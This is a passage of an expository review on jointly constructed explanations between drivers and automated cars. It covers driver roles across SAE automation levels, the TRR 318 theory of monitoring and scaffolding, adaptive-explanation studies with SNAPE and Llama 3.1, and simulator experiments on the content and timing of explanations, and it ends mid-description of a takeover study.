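# Explanations of automated driving decisions built jointly by driver and car: design and evaluation

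## What it means for a driver and a car to build an explanation together

An automated car makes decisions that the person in the driver's seat sometimes cannot account for, such as braking on an open road, changing lane early, or handing back control. An explanation tells the driver what the car is doing and why. Explanations are usually one-way. Engineers write a message in advance, and the car displays or plays it at a set moment, whether or not the driver takes it in. A co-constructed explanation is a dialogue between driver and car. They work out together what needs explaining, the car adapts to what the driver already understands, and the driver can supply facts that the car lacks.

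How much a driver stands to gain from this depends on the driver's job, and the job changes with the degree of automation.

### Supervisor, fallback driver, passenger

The standard scale of driving automation is *J3016* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International. It defines six levels, from no automation at Level 0 to automation on all ordinary roads at Level 5. The person in the driver's seat has a very different job at each of Levels 2, 3 and 4.

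At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, while the driver watches the road and the system and steps in whenever either requires it. The US road-safety agency NHTSA's plain-language *Levels of Automation* summarizes this as "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3, the system does all the driving under set conditions, such as a traffic jam on a motorway. The person may do something else but must resume driving on request. SAE International distinguishes this readiness from supervision with the example of a fire alarm, which people can respond to without having watched it. At Level 4, the system can also bring the car to a safe stop unaided within its operating area. The person in the driver's seat is then a passenger and may decline an invitation to drive.

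The levels of driving automation describe features, so one person can supervise on the way to the motorway, become a fallback driver in a traffic jam and supervise again afterwards. The levels also define people's roles by what the design requires of them, whatever they actually do, so someone reading a phone while using a Level 2 feature is still the driver.

Supervisors, fallback drivers and passengers need different things from an explanation. A supervisor must constantly judge whether the car is behaving correctly, so the most valuable explanation may be one that reveals a mistake, such as a failure to detect a pedestrian. A fallback driver, who may have been watching a film, needs to know the state of the road and the reason for the handover within seconds. A passenger needs neither kind of explanation to stay safe. Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2025) reviewed 135 papers in *Advancing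 Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* and found a similar division. Up to Level 3, explanations serve situation awareness, safe handovers and well-judged trust; at higher levels, a feeling of safety and control becomes more important. They suggest that the need for explanations may be greatest at the intermediate levels, where the driver is responsible but has little to do. Only 67 of the papers specified an audience: 32 addressed drivers, 8 passengers and 7 both, and the rest dealt with people outside the car. The audience matters when interpreting the evidence, because a passenger's approval of an explanation is a poor guide to how a driver would use it in a takeover.

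Most drivers of automated cars will probably still have to supervise them for some years. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that Mercedes-Benz sold the first Level 3 system certified for US drivers, Drive Pilot, but that it worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph. According to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* (November 2026), the company now prioritizes a Level 2 system that drivers can use in far more places. It expects Level 4 in its private cars only after 2030, though it has not given up on a new Level 3 system. One manufacturer's plans are weak evidence about the whole industry, but *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) also describes Level 2 cars as gradually coming to dominate the consumer market.

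The scale divides the driving between person and machine but neglects how the two might work together, which bears directly on joint explanation. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scale's critics broadly agree on this gap.

### What the driver knows, expects and relies on

Situation awareness is a driver's grasp of the traffic around the car. The usual definition, which Wang and colleagues quote, is perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. For example, a driver might notice brake lights two cars ahead, take them to mark the end of a queue and expect the next car to brake.

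A mental model, the person's working idea of what the system can do and how it decides, lasts longer. A driver whose car has held its lane through every bend so far may assume that it will cope equally well with the temporary yellow lines at roadworks. Nothing in the driving until then would have corrected the assumption. Wrong models can be very common. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, when not even a Level 3 car had reached the European market.

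A takeover request is the car's signal that the driver must resume control. SAE International calls it a "request to intervene" and uses that term only for Level 3. In one of its examples, a motorway system needs visible lane lines. If the lines are worn for a short stretch, the system keeps driving by following the vehicle in front and its digital map. If they stay hidden for longer, it issues the request. A Level 2 driver may get similar warnings but cannot rely on them, because the system cannot warn of a hazard it has failed to detect.

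Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is. A driver with calibrated trust relaxes while the car follows other traffic on a dry motorway, and keeps a foot near the brake when heavy spray obscures the cameras. Too much trust leads people to leave the system unsupervised, while people who trust it too little switch off a system that could help them. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, argue that calibration comes from experience, and that it depends on the range of situations a driver has met, including malfunctions, as well as the distance driven. An explanation might give drivers a little of that experience before they meet those situations on the road.

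### Five forms of explanation

The forms below are ordered by how much the driver contributes. More contribution is not always better, since a driver with two seconds to brake has no time for a conversation.

| Form | What the driver contributes | What it adds to the form before |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing; the driver guesses from the car's movements | – |
| One-way | Nothing; the car fixes content and timing | A stated action or reason |
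| On-demand | A request for more | Control over the amount of detail |
| Question-and-answer | Free questions | Control over the subject |
| Co-constructed | Questions, signs of what is clear or unclear, and facts of the driver's own | A check on understanding, and a way for the driver to inform the car |

A Level 2 car on a motorway comes up behind a lorry and slows down. The driver glances at the overtaking lane on the left, which looks free, and expects the car to overtake. But the car's sensors have detected a motorcycle that the driver missed, approaching fast from behind in that lane.

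Without an explanation, the driver has to guess why the car acted as it did, such as whether the system is too cautious or a sensor has failed. Guessing that the car is wrong is dangerous, because the driver may then take the wheel and steer out in front of a motorcycle.

A one-way message can prevent this in a few words. "Staying behind the lorry, motorcycle approaching on the left" gives the reason for slowing down, while "Slowing down" only repeats what the driver already feels. *When2Talk* (2026) cites research in which giving reasons improved understanding and trust compared with describing the action alone. A symbol on a display could carry the same content. In either form, a driver who has been watching the motorcycle in the mirror gets the same message as one who hasn't noticed it. Sending the message every time is also a problem, as Tekkesinoglu and colleagues report that constant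 explanations of routine manoeuvres quickly overwhelm people.

The on-demand version starts with "Waiting to overtake" and mentions the motorcycle only if the driver asks for more. This suits the driver who has already seen the motorcycle, but the one who is sure the lane is free may not think to ask.

In the question-and-answer version, the driver can ask why the car is not overtaking, or how long it will stay behind the lorry, and get an answer to that question. Suppose the answer to the first question is that a vehicle is approaching on the left. The vehicle is a motorcycle that has just entered the blind spot, so the driver checks the mirror for a car, sees none and concludes that the system has made a mistake. The answer was correct, but it has made the driver more confident in a wrong belief, and the system cannot detect this.

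Co-construction is meant to catch this. The term comes from research on explanation between people, and the German research centre TRR 318 has adapted it to AI. In TRR 318's glossary, *Sprache für die Beschreibung von Erklärprozessen*, partners "jointly negotiate both the explanandum and the form of understanding", the explanandum being whatever needs explaining. Suppose a driver on the motorway remarks that the left lane is free. This could be a complaint about the car's caution or a question about its overtaking rules, so the system asks whether the driver has seen anything coming from behind. The driver has not, and that settles the explanandum. The system leaves out the lorry's speed and the size of the gap and gives only the missing fact, that a motorcycle is approaching fast on the left. To check that the driver has understood, it asks where the motorcycle is. The driver looks over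 a shoulder, finds it and says so.

The driver then adds that overtaking would be pointless anyway, having just seen a sign saying that the left lane closes ahead. The car's map does not show the closure, and its cameras did not read the sign. The system had planned to overtake once the motorcycle passed, but it drops that plan when the driver mentions the closure. The whole exchange takes perhaps fifteen seconds and is possible only because the car can wait safely behind the lorry.

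The theory of joint explanation calls it "monitoring" when the system checks the driver's understanding, and "scaffolding" when it chooses to supply only the missing fact. (In J3016, "monitor" instead refers to watching the road, the vehicle or the user's performance of a role.) TRR 318 also distinguishes two things the driver may gain from an explanation. Comprehension here means knowing why the car held back. Enabledness is the ability to act on the explanation, here by leaving the wheel alone now and checking the blind spot before overruling the car next time.

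Tekkesinoglu and colleagues describe a study by Wiegand and others in which users wanted to influence the car's driving, for instance by telling it that a pedestrian was not going to cross. But in a literature search covering 2018 to 2023, Tekkesinoglu and colleagues found no work that built users' own observations into explanations. A driver who is wrong about the lane closure leaves the car behind a lorry for a minute, whereas one who is wrong about the pedestrian may cause the car to hit someone. A system could therefore act on the driver's word about the lane closure without much verification, but it would need its own evidence about the pedestrian.

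Time also limits how much dialogue can help during a takeover. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 3 car with a failed radar sensor slows down but keeps driving for several seconds after issuing a takeover request. Some cars on the road give far less notice. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, from 2025, reports tests in which two cars issued a warning only about half a second before leaving the lane, compared with an average driver reaction time of about 2.7 seconds. Neither interval is long enough for a conversation, so most of the dialogue has to happen beforehand, when it can improve the driver's mental model of the car or awareness of the road.

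### Measuring understanding, trust and takeover

Researchers usually test understanding with a quiz or a prediction task. In a quiz, they might ask why the car stayed behind the lorry, which a driver can answer by repeating the message. A prediction task probes the driver's mental model more deeply. The researcher stops the scene and asks what the car will do next, or describes a new scene with a van in place of the motorcycle. Situation awareness needs a separate test. In the study *Highly automated driving*, participants saw an incomplete picture of the traffic right after a simulated takeover and marked the other vehicles they had noticed. A driver might place every vehicle correctly and still not know why the car gave up control.

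Studies commonly measure trust with a rating scale, often alongside a measure of behaviour such as compliance, meaning whether the driver follows the car's advice or lets it carry on. *Trust in Automated Vehicles*, a 2024 editorial, warns that many methods of measuring trust lack reliability and recommends always pairing questionnaires with a measure that can track changes during the drive. One candidate is how much drivers engage in other tasks while the car drives. A higher trust score is an improvement only if the driver trusted the system too little before, so a study that does not vary or report the system's reliability cannot show that drivers' trust is calibrated to it.

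Takeover time is one of the two parts of takeover performance. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a 2026 review, adopts a definition in which it runs from the start of the request to the start of manual driving. The terms vary so much that the review left out studies with other definitions. In the tests of real cars with half-second warnings, for example, "takeover reaction time" means this interval, and "takeover time" means the period between the driver's intervention and a collision.

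Takeover quality covers what the driver does with the controls. Researchers record lane position because sideways deviation indicates the risk of leaving the lane, as *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* explains. They also look at how steady the steering is and how the speed changes. *ViE-Take*, a 2025 dataset of takeovers, adds jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and the minimum time to collision, which indicates how close the car came to a rear-end crash. *Highly automated driving* used a much cruder measure, counting a takeover as successful if the driver hit no other vehicle.

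Improving one of these outcomes may not improve another. Wang and colleagues tested one-way displays with Level 2 drivers in a simulator. Marking what the car had detected improved situation awareness most, while showing its planned path increased trust most. Better understanding can even lower trust, justifiably, if the driver learns about a weakness in the system. The driver behind the lorry has learned that the car can detect a motorcycle in the blind spot but can miss a lane closure. Those two lessons might cancel out in a general trust questionnaire, even though the driver now knows better when to rely on the car.

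Takeover measures are a less direct way to evaluate an explanation. A driver can understand why the car brakes without being ready to take control, and talking to the car may delay the driver's response to a takeover request. A slower response can also be safer if the driver uses the extra second to check the left lane.

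## The theory of joint explanation and its tests outside the car

The theory of co-constructed explanation comes from research on how people talk to each other. Computer scientists have since built parts of it into programs that explain a board game, black holes or the sleep cycle, and measured how well people understood the subject afterwards. The participants sat at a screen with time to read, which limits how far the results apply to drivers and passengers.

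### How two people arrive at an explanation

Katharina Rohlfing, one of the two spokespersons of TRR 318, set out the theory with many colleagues in 2021. She told Nienhaus in *Developing explanations together* that most explanations between people start with a monologue, but the listener usually takes an active part.

Rohlfing argues that the two parties first have to settle what needs explaining. This is hard because people often discover what they don't understand only once they are talking. Her group gives the example of a job seeker to whom an algorithm recommends an unusual combination of training courses. The job seeker may want the reasons so that she can dispute the recommendation, or she may accept it and want to know what to do next. Her question may also change as she learns more about the new field. An engineer who writes the explanation in advance has to guess which question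 she will have.

The explainer also has to estimate how much the listener understands. In simplified notation, *U* is what the listener understands at a given moment, *M* is the explainer's estimate of it, and *G* is what the explainer wants the listener to understand. The explainer cannot observe *U*, only signs of it, such as a question, a puzzled look or a wrong move. Monitoring means using those signs to correct *M*.

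Scaffolding means choosing the next piece of help according to the gap between *G* and *M*. The term comes from studies of adults helping children with a task. The adult helps more when the child struggles, focuses on what the child can almost do alone, and withdraws help as the child improves. The goal can also change, for instance when an explainer describing how an engine works realizes that the listener only wants to drive.

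If the estimate *M* is too low, the explainer repeats what the listener already knows, and if it is too high, the explainer stops too early, as with the driver who looked for a car and missed the motorcycle.

The listener meanwhile judges the explainer, for example to gauge how much detail to expect. Each therefore has a partner model, a picture of the other's knowledge, general traits and role in the conversation, and revises it as they talk. Each can also help the other, as the driver did by reporting the lane closure.

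Rohlfing's group adds that explaining is a social practice with familiar steps. Someone raises a topic, the two people agree on what is puzzling, one of them explains the connections, and they end the discussion and return to what they were doing. People also bring expectations about who knows more and who may interrupt. These expectations don't fit a Level 2 car well, because the system has the information about its plan while the driver is responsible for the driving.

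The theory has several roots, including the work of the computer scientist Tim Miller, who argued in 2019 that AI researchers should learn from how people explain things to each other. In his account, people pick out a few causes that suit the listener and present them as part of a conversation. Rohlfing's group agrees, but objects that Miller still describes explanation as a transfer of knowledge from someone who has it to someone who lacks it. If explanation is a transfer, a car with a good enough profile of its driver could select the right message at the outset, but no profile made beforehand will be enough if the question itself takes shape during the conversation.

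The idea of monitoring comes from research on grounding, the process by which speakers establish that they have understood each other. Through grounding, speakers build common ground. Fisher (2025) points out in *Adaptive Explanations* that common ground requires both people to know something and each to be aware that the other knows it. Suppose the driver has seen the motorcycle in the mirror and the car's sensors have detected it too. Until one of them signals this, the driver may worry that the car has missed it, and the car may issue an unnecessary warning.

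In a 2004 study by the psychologists Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych, one person instructed another in building Lego models. Pairs who could not monitor each other at all made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. This is strong evidence that monitoring matters when giving instructions, but Rohlfing's group acknowledges that researchers still have to verify such findings for explanations.

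The self-explanation effect is another reason to let the listener talk. Chi and colleagues found in 1994 that students understood a text better when prompted to explain it to themselves as they read. Explaining makes people connect new information with what they already know and reveals gaps in their understanding. A driver who has to say where the motorcycle is may therefore benefit from working it out, even if the system doesn't use the answer.

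### Turning the theory into an algorithm

In *Towards a Computational Architecture for Co-Constructive Explainable Systems*, Booshehri, Buschmeier and colleagues (2024) propose a general design for such programs. They relate it to MAPE-K, a standard control loop for software that adapts to changing conditions. The loop has four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) that share a store of knowledge. During an explanation, the program registers the listener's reaction, works out what it implies about their understanding, chooses what to say next and says it, then repeats the loop.

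Robrecht and Kopp, in *SNAPE* (2023), put numbers to such a loop. Their program explains Quarto, a board game in which players try to complete a row of four pieces that share a feature, and in which your opponent chooses the piece you must place. The program works through the game in blocks, such as the board or the pieces. It treats each block as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of step-by-step choices with uncertain results:

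- The state is the list of facts in the block, each with a level of understanding, *L*. A fact has no value until the program mentions it.
- The actions are to provide a new fact or to deepen one that the program has already mentioned. It can deepen a fact by repeating it, adding a detail or giving an example.
- The transition probabilities are the chances that a move raises the listener's understanding.
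- The reward on each turn is the number of facts whose *L* exceeds 0.75, minus the total number of facts in the block. Three missing facts therefore cost 3 points per turn. Completing the block earns 100.

The chances and the gains depend on the partner model, which here consists mainly of the listener's estimated expertise, *E*, and attentiveness, *A*, along with the facts they seem to have understood. Providing a fact of complexity *c* always succeeds and sets *L* to *E* / *c*. If a deepening move succeeds, the new level is

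*L* + (1 − *L*) / *c* × (*k* + *E*) / 2

where *k* is 0.4 for a repetition, 0.6 for an added detail and 0.9 for an example. The chances of success run the other way, at 0.9*A*, 0.6*A* and 0.4*A*. Robrecht and Kopp assume that an example demands more of the listener, so it teaches more when it works but fails more often.

Suppose that one fact is left in a block, that you win by building a row. It is a simple fact (*c* = 1), and the program estimates the listener's expertise at 0.5 and attentiveness at 0.6. Mentioning the fact sets *L* to 0.5. If the listener then says nothing, the program has these options:

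| Move | *L* if it succeeds | Chance of success | Average turns to get past 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the fact | 0.725 | 54% | 3.7 |
| Add a detail | 0.775 | 36% | 2.8 |
| Give an example | 0.85 | 24% | 4.2 |

Adding a detail is the best choice. A repetition is more likely to work, but one success leaves *L* just short of the threshold, so the program would need a second success. SNAPE makes such choices with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and favours the move that leads to the best results.

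The listener's reaction then overrides the prediction. A positive response sets *L* to 0.9, a negative one resets it, and after silence the program relies on its prediction. At the end of the block, the program also updates the partner model. The new attentiveness is the average of the old value and the share of turns that drew a response. If the listener responded to two turns out of eight, *A* falls from 0.6 to 0.425. Adding a detail now has a 26% chance of success, and the same kind of fact would take 3.9 turns on average instead of 2.8. Robrecht and Kopp call the decision problem "non-stationary" because its rules change during the conversation.

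They tested this first version on simulated listeners. Whatever the starting values, the program's estimates of expertise and attentiveness settled within about four blocks at values that matched the feedback. This shows that the updating works as designed, but it cannot show that real people's feedback reveals what they understand. The constants in the formulas are also the designers' assumptions.

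The successor, which *SNAPE-PM* (2025) describes in full, has a richer partner model. It estimates the listener's expertise, cognitive load (how much of their working memory is in use), attentiveness and cooperativeness, assigning probabilities to low, medium and high levels of each. It bases these estimates on clicks on a smiling or frowning face, typed questions, and how slowly and hesitantly the person types. Cognitive load determines how much the program says at once. At an estimated load of 0.6, it can present two simple facts or one harder one. The reward for a new fact also depends on how well the listener has understood the facts it builds on, so the program is less likely to move on too soon.

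### What happened when people used these programs

*A Study on the Benefits and Drawbacks of Adaptivity in AI-generated Explanations* (Robrecht et al., 2023) reports the first test with people. The test compared a program that kept adapting during the conversation with one that adapted in a fixed way and one that did not adapt. Both adaptive programs improved general understanding of the game, but only the one that kept adapting led to significantly better deep understanding.

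*Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026) then tested the newer program in a larger study. The researchers divided 199 people among three versions of an online explanation of Quarto. The baseline was a one-way explanation that stated each fact once. A "knowledge-adaptive" version let people react and ask questions, but tracked only which facts they seemed to have understood. The fully adaptive version also updated its estimates of the four traits. Everyone then answered a 32-item questionnaire that included choosing moves in game situations.

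The fully adaptive version led to significantly higher scores than the baseline on both general and deep understanding. The knowledge-adaptive version fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. The researchers conclude that modelling the traits helps the program explain more effectively, but that goes further than their data, because the comparison that isolates the traits, between the two adaptive versions, showed no significant difference.

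The adaptive versions also gave people more explanation, and that alone may be why people learned more from them. They took about 146 turns, compared with 80 for the baseline, because only they repeated and elaborated on facts. Each turn stayed on the screen for five to eight seconds, so the adaptive versions lasted roughly 12 to 19 minutes and the baseline 7 to 11, not counting pauses for typing. A fixed explanation as long as the adaptive ones, with the same examples and repetitions for everyone, would have been a fairer comparison.

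Participants felt more in control of the adaptive explanations but found them less consistent than the baseline. They also found the fully adaptive one less structured and less relevant than the baseline. Participants were probably irritated that the program sometimes recognized a question correctly but explained something else first, because the person had not yet understood the facts that the answer depended on. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) cites studies in which interactive explanations improved understanding but took longer and left users less satisfied, and others in which adaptive explanations did not consistently beat non-adaptive ones.

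SNAPE needs a hand-built store of facts about its subject. A large language model can already discuss almost any subject, so prompting one to explain co-constructively would take less work. Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*. The team included Robrecht and Kopp, so it had no obvious reason to want the theory to fail.

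The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, and gave it one of two prompts. In the plain prompt, they told it to act as an explainer. In the co-constructive prompt, they told it to monitor and scaffold, and defined both terms. People recruited online talked with the model by text for up to 15 minutes about Quarto, black holes or the human sleep cycle, aiming to learn enough to explain the topic to someone else. Of the 300 who finished, the researchers kept the 277 who had asked about their topic.

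Afterwards, the participants took a comprehension test of 14 true-or-false statements and an enabledness test of five multiple-choice questions on applying what they had learned. They also rated how co-constructive the model had been.

| Average result | Plain prompt | Co-constructive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rated co-constructiveness (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Objective comprehension | 75.1% | 74.6% |
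| Enabledness | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| Length of conversation (min:s) | 12:26 | 13:25 |
| Participant's messages | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| Sentences per reply from the model | 17.8 | 12.0 |

The prompt led the model to give shorter replies and ask more questions, while participants wrote more messages and more often stated things themselves. Their ratings show that they noticed the difference. But neither comprehension nor enabledness differed significantly between the groups. The study could have missed a modest effect. If the two groups were of similar size, the scores are compatible with anything from about 4 points worse to 3 points better on comprehension, and from about 3 points worse to 8 points better on enabledness. Since the researchers did not test objective knowledge beforehand, they could compare only final scores, not how much each person had learned.

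Although the average scores were similar, fewer participants got 10 of the 14 statements right with the co-constructive prompt, and more scored either higher or lower. Fichtel and colleagues take this as a sign that the approach helped some people and not others. They may be right, but the evidence is slight, because the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, rose only from 15.6 to 16.6 percentage points. They describe a comparable pattern for enabledness, even though its standard deviation fell from 23.8 to 21.9.

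They also looked for a self-explanation effect. With the co-constructive prompt, participants who did more of the explaining themselves tended to score higher on comprehension, but the link was weak (Kendall's tau = 0.16). If you picked two participants at random, the one who had explained more would also have the higher score about 58% of the time, ignoring ties, compared with 50% by chance. Explaining may not have caused the higher scores, since people who already know a subject find it easier to explain. Comprehension was linked just as strongly to how much the model explained (0.17), so these results give little reason to have it explain less.

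Fichtel and colleagues argue that the result was disappointing because the model asked questions to check understanding but did not reliably adapt to the answers. They compared the readability of its explanations before and after participants signalled that they had not understood. The text became about 10% simpler for sleep and 8.5% simpler for black holes, but more than twice as complex for Quarto. Only 14 exchanges could be used for this comparison, two of them about Quarto, so the figures are little more than anecdotal. The transcripts are more telling, because they show that the model kept asking people what they would like to hear about next, which left them to find the gaps in their own understanding.

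It is reasonable to blame the failure on a poor explainer, and current language models are much more capable than Llama 3.1. But if researchers take every success as support for the theory and blame every failure on the program, no experiment could count against the theory. It would help to test first whether the program accurately estimates what people understand, and then, separately, whether acting on an accurate estimate improves learning.

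The two main studies may conflict less than they seem to, because they used different baselines. The baseline in the Quarto study was a one-way explanation. In Fichtel and colleagues' study, it was a question-and-answer explanation, because people with the plain prompt could ask whatever they liked. Together, the results suggest that people learn more when they can respond than when they only read, though the explanation is longer. They do not establish that monitoring and scaffolding add anything once people can ask questions freely.

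### What changes in a moving car

The experiments allowed people to take their time. Even the SNAPE-PM display, which moved on by itself, paused whenever somebody began to type. A car at 100 km/h travels between 140 and 220 metres in the time that SNAPE-PM shows one sentence. Speech is faster. Fisher cites research in which conversational turns last about two seconds on average, with pauses of 0.2 seconds between speakers. Even at that pace, a question, an answer and a check on understanding take around six seconds.

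Traffic also changes during the conversation, whereas the rules of Quarto do not. The motorcycle may have passed before the driver finishes asking about it, and the system then has to decide whether the question still matters. Philipp Cimiano, the other spokesperson of TRR 318, told Nienhaus that language models often fail to take the specific situation into account. The centre's second phase, which runs from 2026 to 2029 according to Paderborn University's *TRR 318-2*, is about systems that work out the relevant context together with the user.

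A more awkward problem is that SNAPE treats silence as a sign that the listener is not paying attention. In the worked example, silence led it to expect to need more turns for each fact, and the version in the 2026 study also reminded people to respond if they had been silent for five turns. But a silent Level 2 driver may be watching the road, as they should. A program that responds to silence by talking more would distract drivers most when they are busiest. A partner model for driving therefore has to separate attention to the explanation from attention to the traffic, and the program has to be able to stop talking. People in a Level 4 car, or in a Level 3 car on a quiet stretch, are more like the participants in these experiments.

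The Quarto program's task was also easier than a car's because its database contained the correct rules. A car may not have the real reasons for its decisions in a form it can report. If a neural network chose to brake and a separate language model explains why, the explanation may be plausible and wrong. The 2026 study cites research showing that language models do not report their own reasoning faithfully. Adapting the explanation to the driver could make this worse, since a false reason that fits what the driver already believes is easy to accept.

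One remedy is to tie the conversation to records of what the system did. Kalo, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance*, built a chatbot that answers questions about a machine-learning result using records of the data and methods behind it. In one conversation about how a system had defined Oscar-winning actors, the user asked about actors who had won in another category. The chatbot replied that its records did not cover this, which is better than inventing a rule. The test was limited, because language models played the users in three-turn conversations and another model graded the answers. Average grades for correctness and fidelity ranged from 4.2 to 5 out of 5, depending on the type of user. At best, these grades show that the chatbot stuck to its records. In a car, the records would also have to capture what actually caused the car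 to brake.

None of these programs let the listener change what was being explained. People could tell Llama how they slept, but they couldn't change how sleep works, and a Quarto player's questions only affected which facts from a fixed set came next. By contrast, a driver who reports a closed lane changes what the car will do next, so the system may then have a new plan to explain.

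## Experiments with one-way explanations in automated cars

A dialogue takes more of the driver's time and attention than a fixed message, so a joint explanation is worth using only if it works better than a one-way message with the right content at the right moment, not just better than no explanation. Researchers have spent more than a decade studying what makes a good one-way message, mostly with driving simulators and videos.

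### Reasons, actions and timing

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo and colleagues, 2015) describes an early experiment on the content of explanations. The simulated car could take control from the driver and brake suddenly to avoid an obstacle. Before it did so, drivers heard a description of the action ("The car is braking"), a reason for it ("Obstacle ahead"), both or nothing. Those who heard both drove most safely, and those who heard only the action drove worst. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) attributes the worst result to drivers trying to take back control without understanding why the car had braked. The driver stuck behind the lorry could make the same mistake after hearing only "Slowing down".

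*To Explain or Not to Explain* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports that drivers preferred hearing the reason alone and had more negative feelings when they heard both parts. The message with both parts was the safest, but it also demanded the most mental effort. Designers who only ask drivers which message they like may therefore choose a less safe one.

Koo and colleagues always gave the message before the car acted. Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, tested whether the timing matters. They put 32 people in a simulator of a Level 4 car and never asked them to take control, so the participants were passengers in all but name. Each person went on four drives of six to eight minutes, and on each drive the car did three unexpected but reasonable things, such as changing lane to avoid a stopped truck. It explained itself differently on each drive:

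- It gave no reasons.
- It gave a spoken reason seven seconds before acting.
- It gave a spoken reason within a second after acting.
- It gave a reason and then asked for permission to act.

Participants trusted the car most when it gave its reason before acting. The differences between the drives accounted for about 13% of the variation in trust ratings, leaving aside differences between people. Reasons given afterwards had no detectable benefit, and when Du and colleagues averaged the "before" and "after" drives, trust was no higher than when the car gave no explanation. Neither anxiety nor mental workload differed significantly between the drives.

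The permission condition is relevant to joint explanation because it gave participants a say. They rated their trust lower when the car asked permission than when it gave a reason in advance, and they thought the car less intelligent when it asked. But when they ranked the four drives by trust, these two ranked about equally. People may like being consulted but also take the question as a sign that the car can't handle the situation, which would be a problem for any system that asks the driver for help.

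Each type of explanation came with different events, which weakens all these comparisons. The car gave reasons in advance when it slowed for an oversized vehicle, changed route to avoid traffic or stopped for a police car. It gave reasons afterwards when, among other things, it swerved around a truck that had stopped abruptly. Some of the difference in trust may come from the events, although the anxiety ratings give no sign that one drive was more frightening than another.

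*Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, a 2025 systematic review by Zhu and colleagues of 59 articles from 2000 to April 2024, also supports the main conclusion. According to the review, reasons work better than descriptions of actions. It recommends giving them before the car acts, but the best interval is still unknown. A car can easily give a reason seven seconds before a planned change of route, but it cannot do so before reacting to a child who runs into the road.

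### How much to explain, and to whom

Shen and colleagues studied when people want an explanation. They showed 18 people, mostly students, 38 short clips of real driving without explanations. The participants imagined themselves as passengers and rated from 1 to 10 how necessary an explanation was. Average ratings for the clips ranged from 2.3 to 8.2, but people often disagreed about the same clip, with a typical standard deviation of 3 points. They disagreed least about emergencies and most about ordinary driving. Participants classed as aggressive drivers gave ratings 18% lower than those classed as cautious.

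Even a near-crash was a poor guide to what an individual wanted. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.18, so it accounted for only about 3% of their variation. Shen and colleagues also trained a model to judge from four seconds of video whether a moment needed an explanation. Given one moment that needed an explanation and one that didn't, the model would pick the correct one 63% to 68% of the time, depending on how strictly "needed" was defined. Random guessing scored 54% to 58% on their test. Today's vision models are far better at recognizing near-crashes, but no model can determine from the road alone which of two people watching the same scene wants to know more.

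Avetisyan and colleagues varied the amount of information. They recruited 340 licensed US drivers online and showed them six videos of a car doing something puzzling. In one, it stops abruptly, and some seconds later a pedestrian crosses from behind a bus. The researchers wrote three messages for each scene, matched to the three parts of situation awareness:

- The shortest message reported what the car had perceived, here a running pedestrian.
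- The middle one added what this meant, that the pedestrian intended to cross.
- The longest also added a forecast, a 90% risk of hitting the pedestrian.

Participants received one of the three messages as text, or as text and speech, while a control group received nothing. The researchers paused each video to ask what was in the scene, what it meant and what might happen next. All three messages raised scores well above the control group's, and differences in the message accounted for about 25% of the variation, which is a large effect for a line of text. However, the first question in the practice example asked which road user was in front of the car, and a message that mentions a pedestrian reveals the answer. The scores show that people took in the message, but they are weaker evidence that people understood the scene. The longer messages did not raise scores significantly more than the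 shortest one, although they contained more of what the questions were about.

Trust followed a different pattern, with only the middle message raising it significantly above the control group's level. The choice of message accounted for just 3% of the variation in trust. The middle message also led to a higher mental workload than the shortest message or no message. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that these participants were working harder to interpret the scene. If so, some extra effort may be a good sign when a person has nothing else to do, but not when they are about to take the wheel.

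The wording of an explanation can change how people feel without telling them anything new. In *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025) showed 270 people online videos of a car following another vehicle, changing lane or braking in an emergency. Each person watched one scene with three kinds of message. The "no explanation" message still reported the car's status or decision, so the study compared reporting an action with also giving a reason for it. The "rational" message added a neutral reason, and the "affective" message gave the same reason in soothing and sympathetic words.

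On a five-point scale, the neutral reason lowered perceived risk by 0.25 points and the soothing one by 0.34, but the difference between the two was not significant. Both reasons also raised trust, though the style of message accounted for only about 2% of the variation. The soothing reason made people feel 0.18 points better than the neutral one did. Neither reason made people more willing to use such a car, or more satisfied with the explanation than when there was none. The satisfaction result suggests that such ratings are an insensitive way to compare explanations.

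Unlike Level 2 drivers, the viewers in Jin and colleagues' study had no driving to do or mistakes to catch. Making Level 2 drivers feel comfortable is risky unless their comfort is good evidence that the car is working properly.

### Explaining a takeover

A fallback driver has to act within seconds, so the timing of an explanation matters even more. In *Why do I have to drive now?* (2018), Körber and colleagues explained the takeover request only after the takeover. According to Du and colleagues' summary, trust did not rise significantly, but drivers felt that they better understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers. An explanation given afterward can neither help nor interfere with the takeover itself. It could improve the driver's mental model for the next one, but a prediction task would test that better than self-reported understanding.

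Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, gave the explanation earlier. Their 23 participants, all licensed drivers in their twenties, played a number puzzle on a tablet while a simulated car drove towards roadworks. Fifteen seconds before the roadworks, a beep told them to take over. Each participant experienced four versions of the handover:

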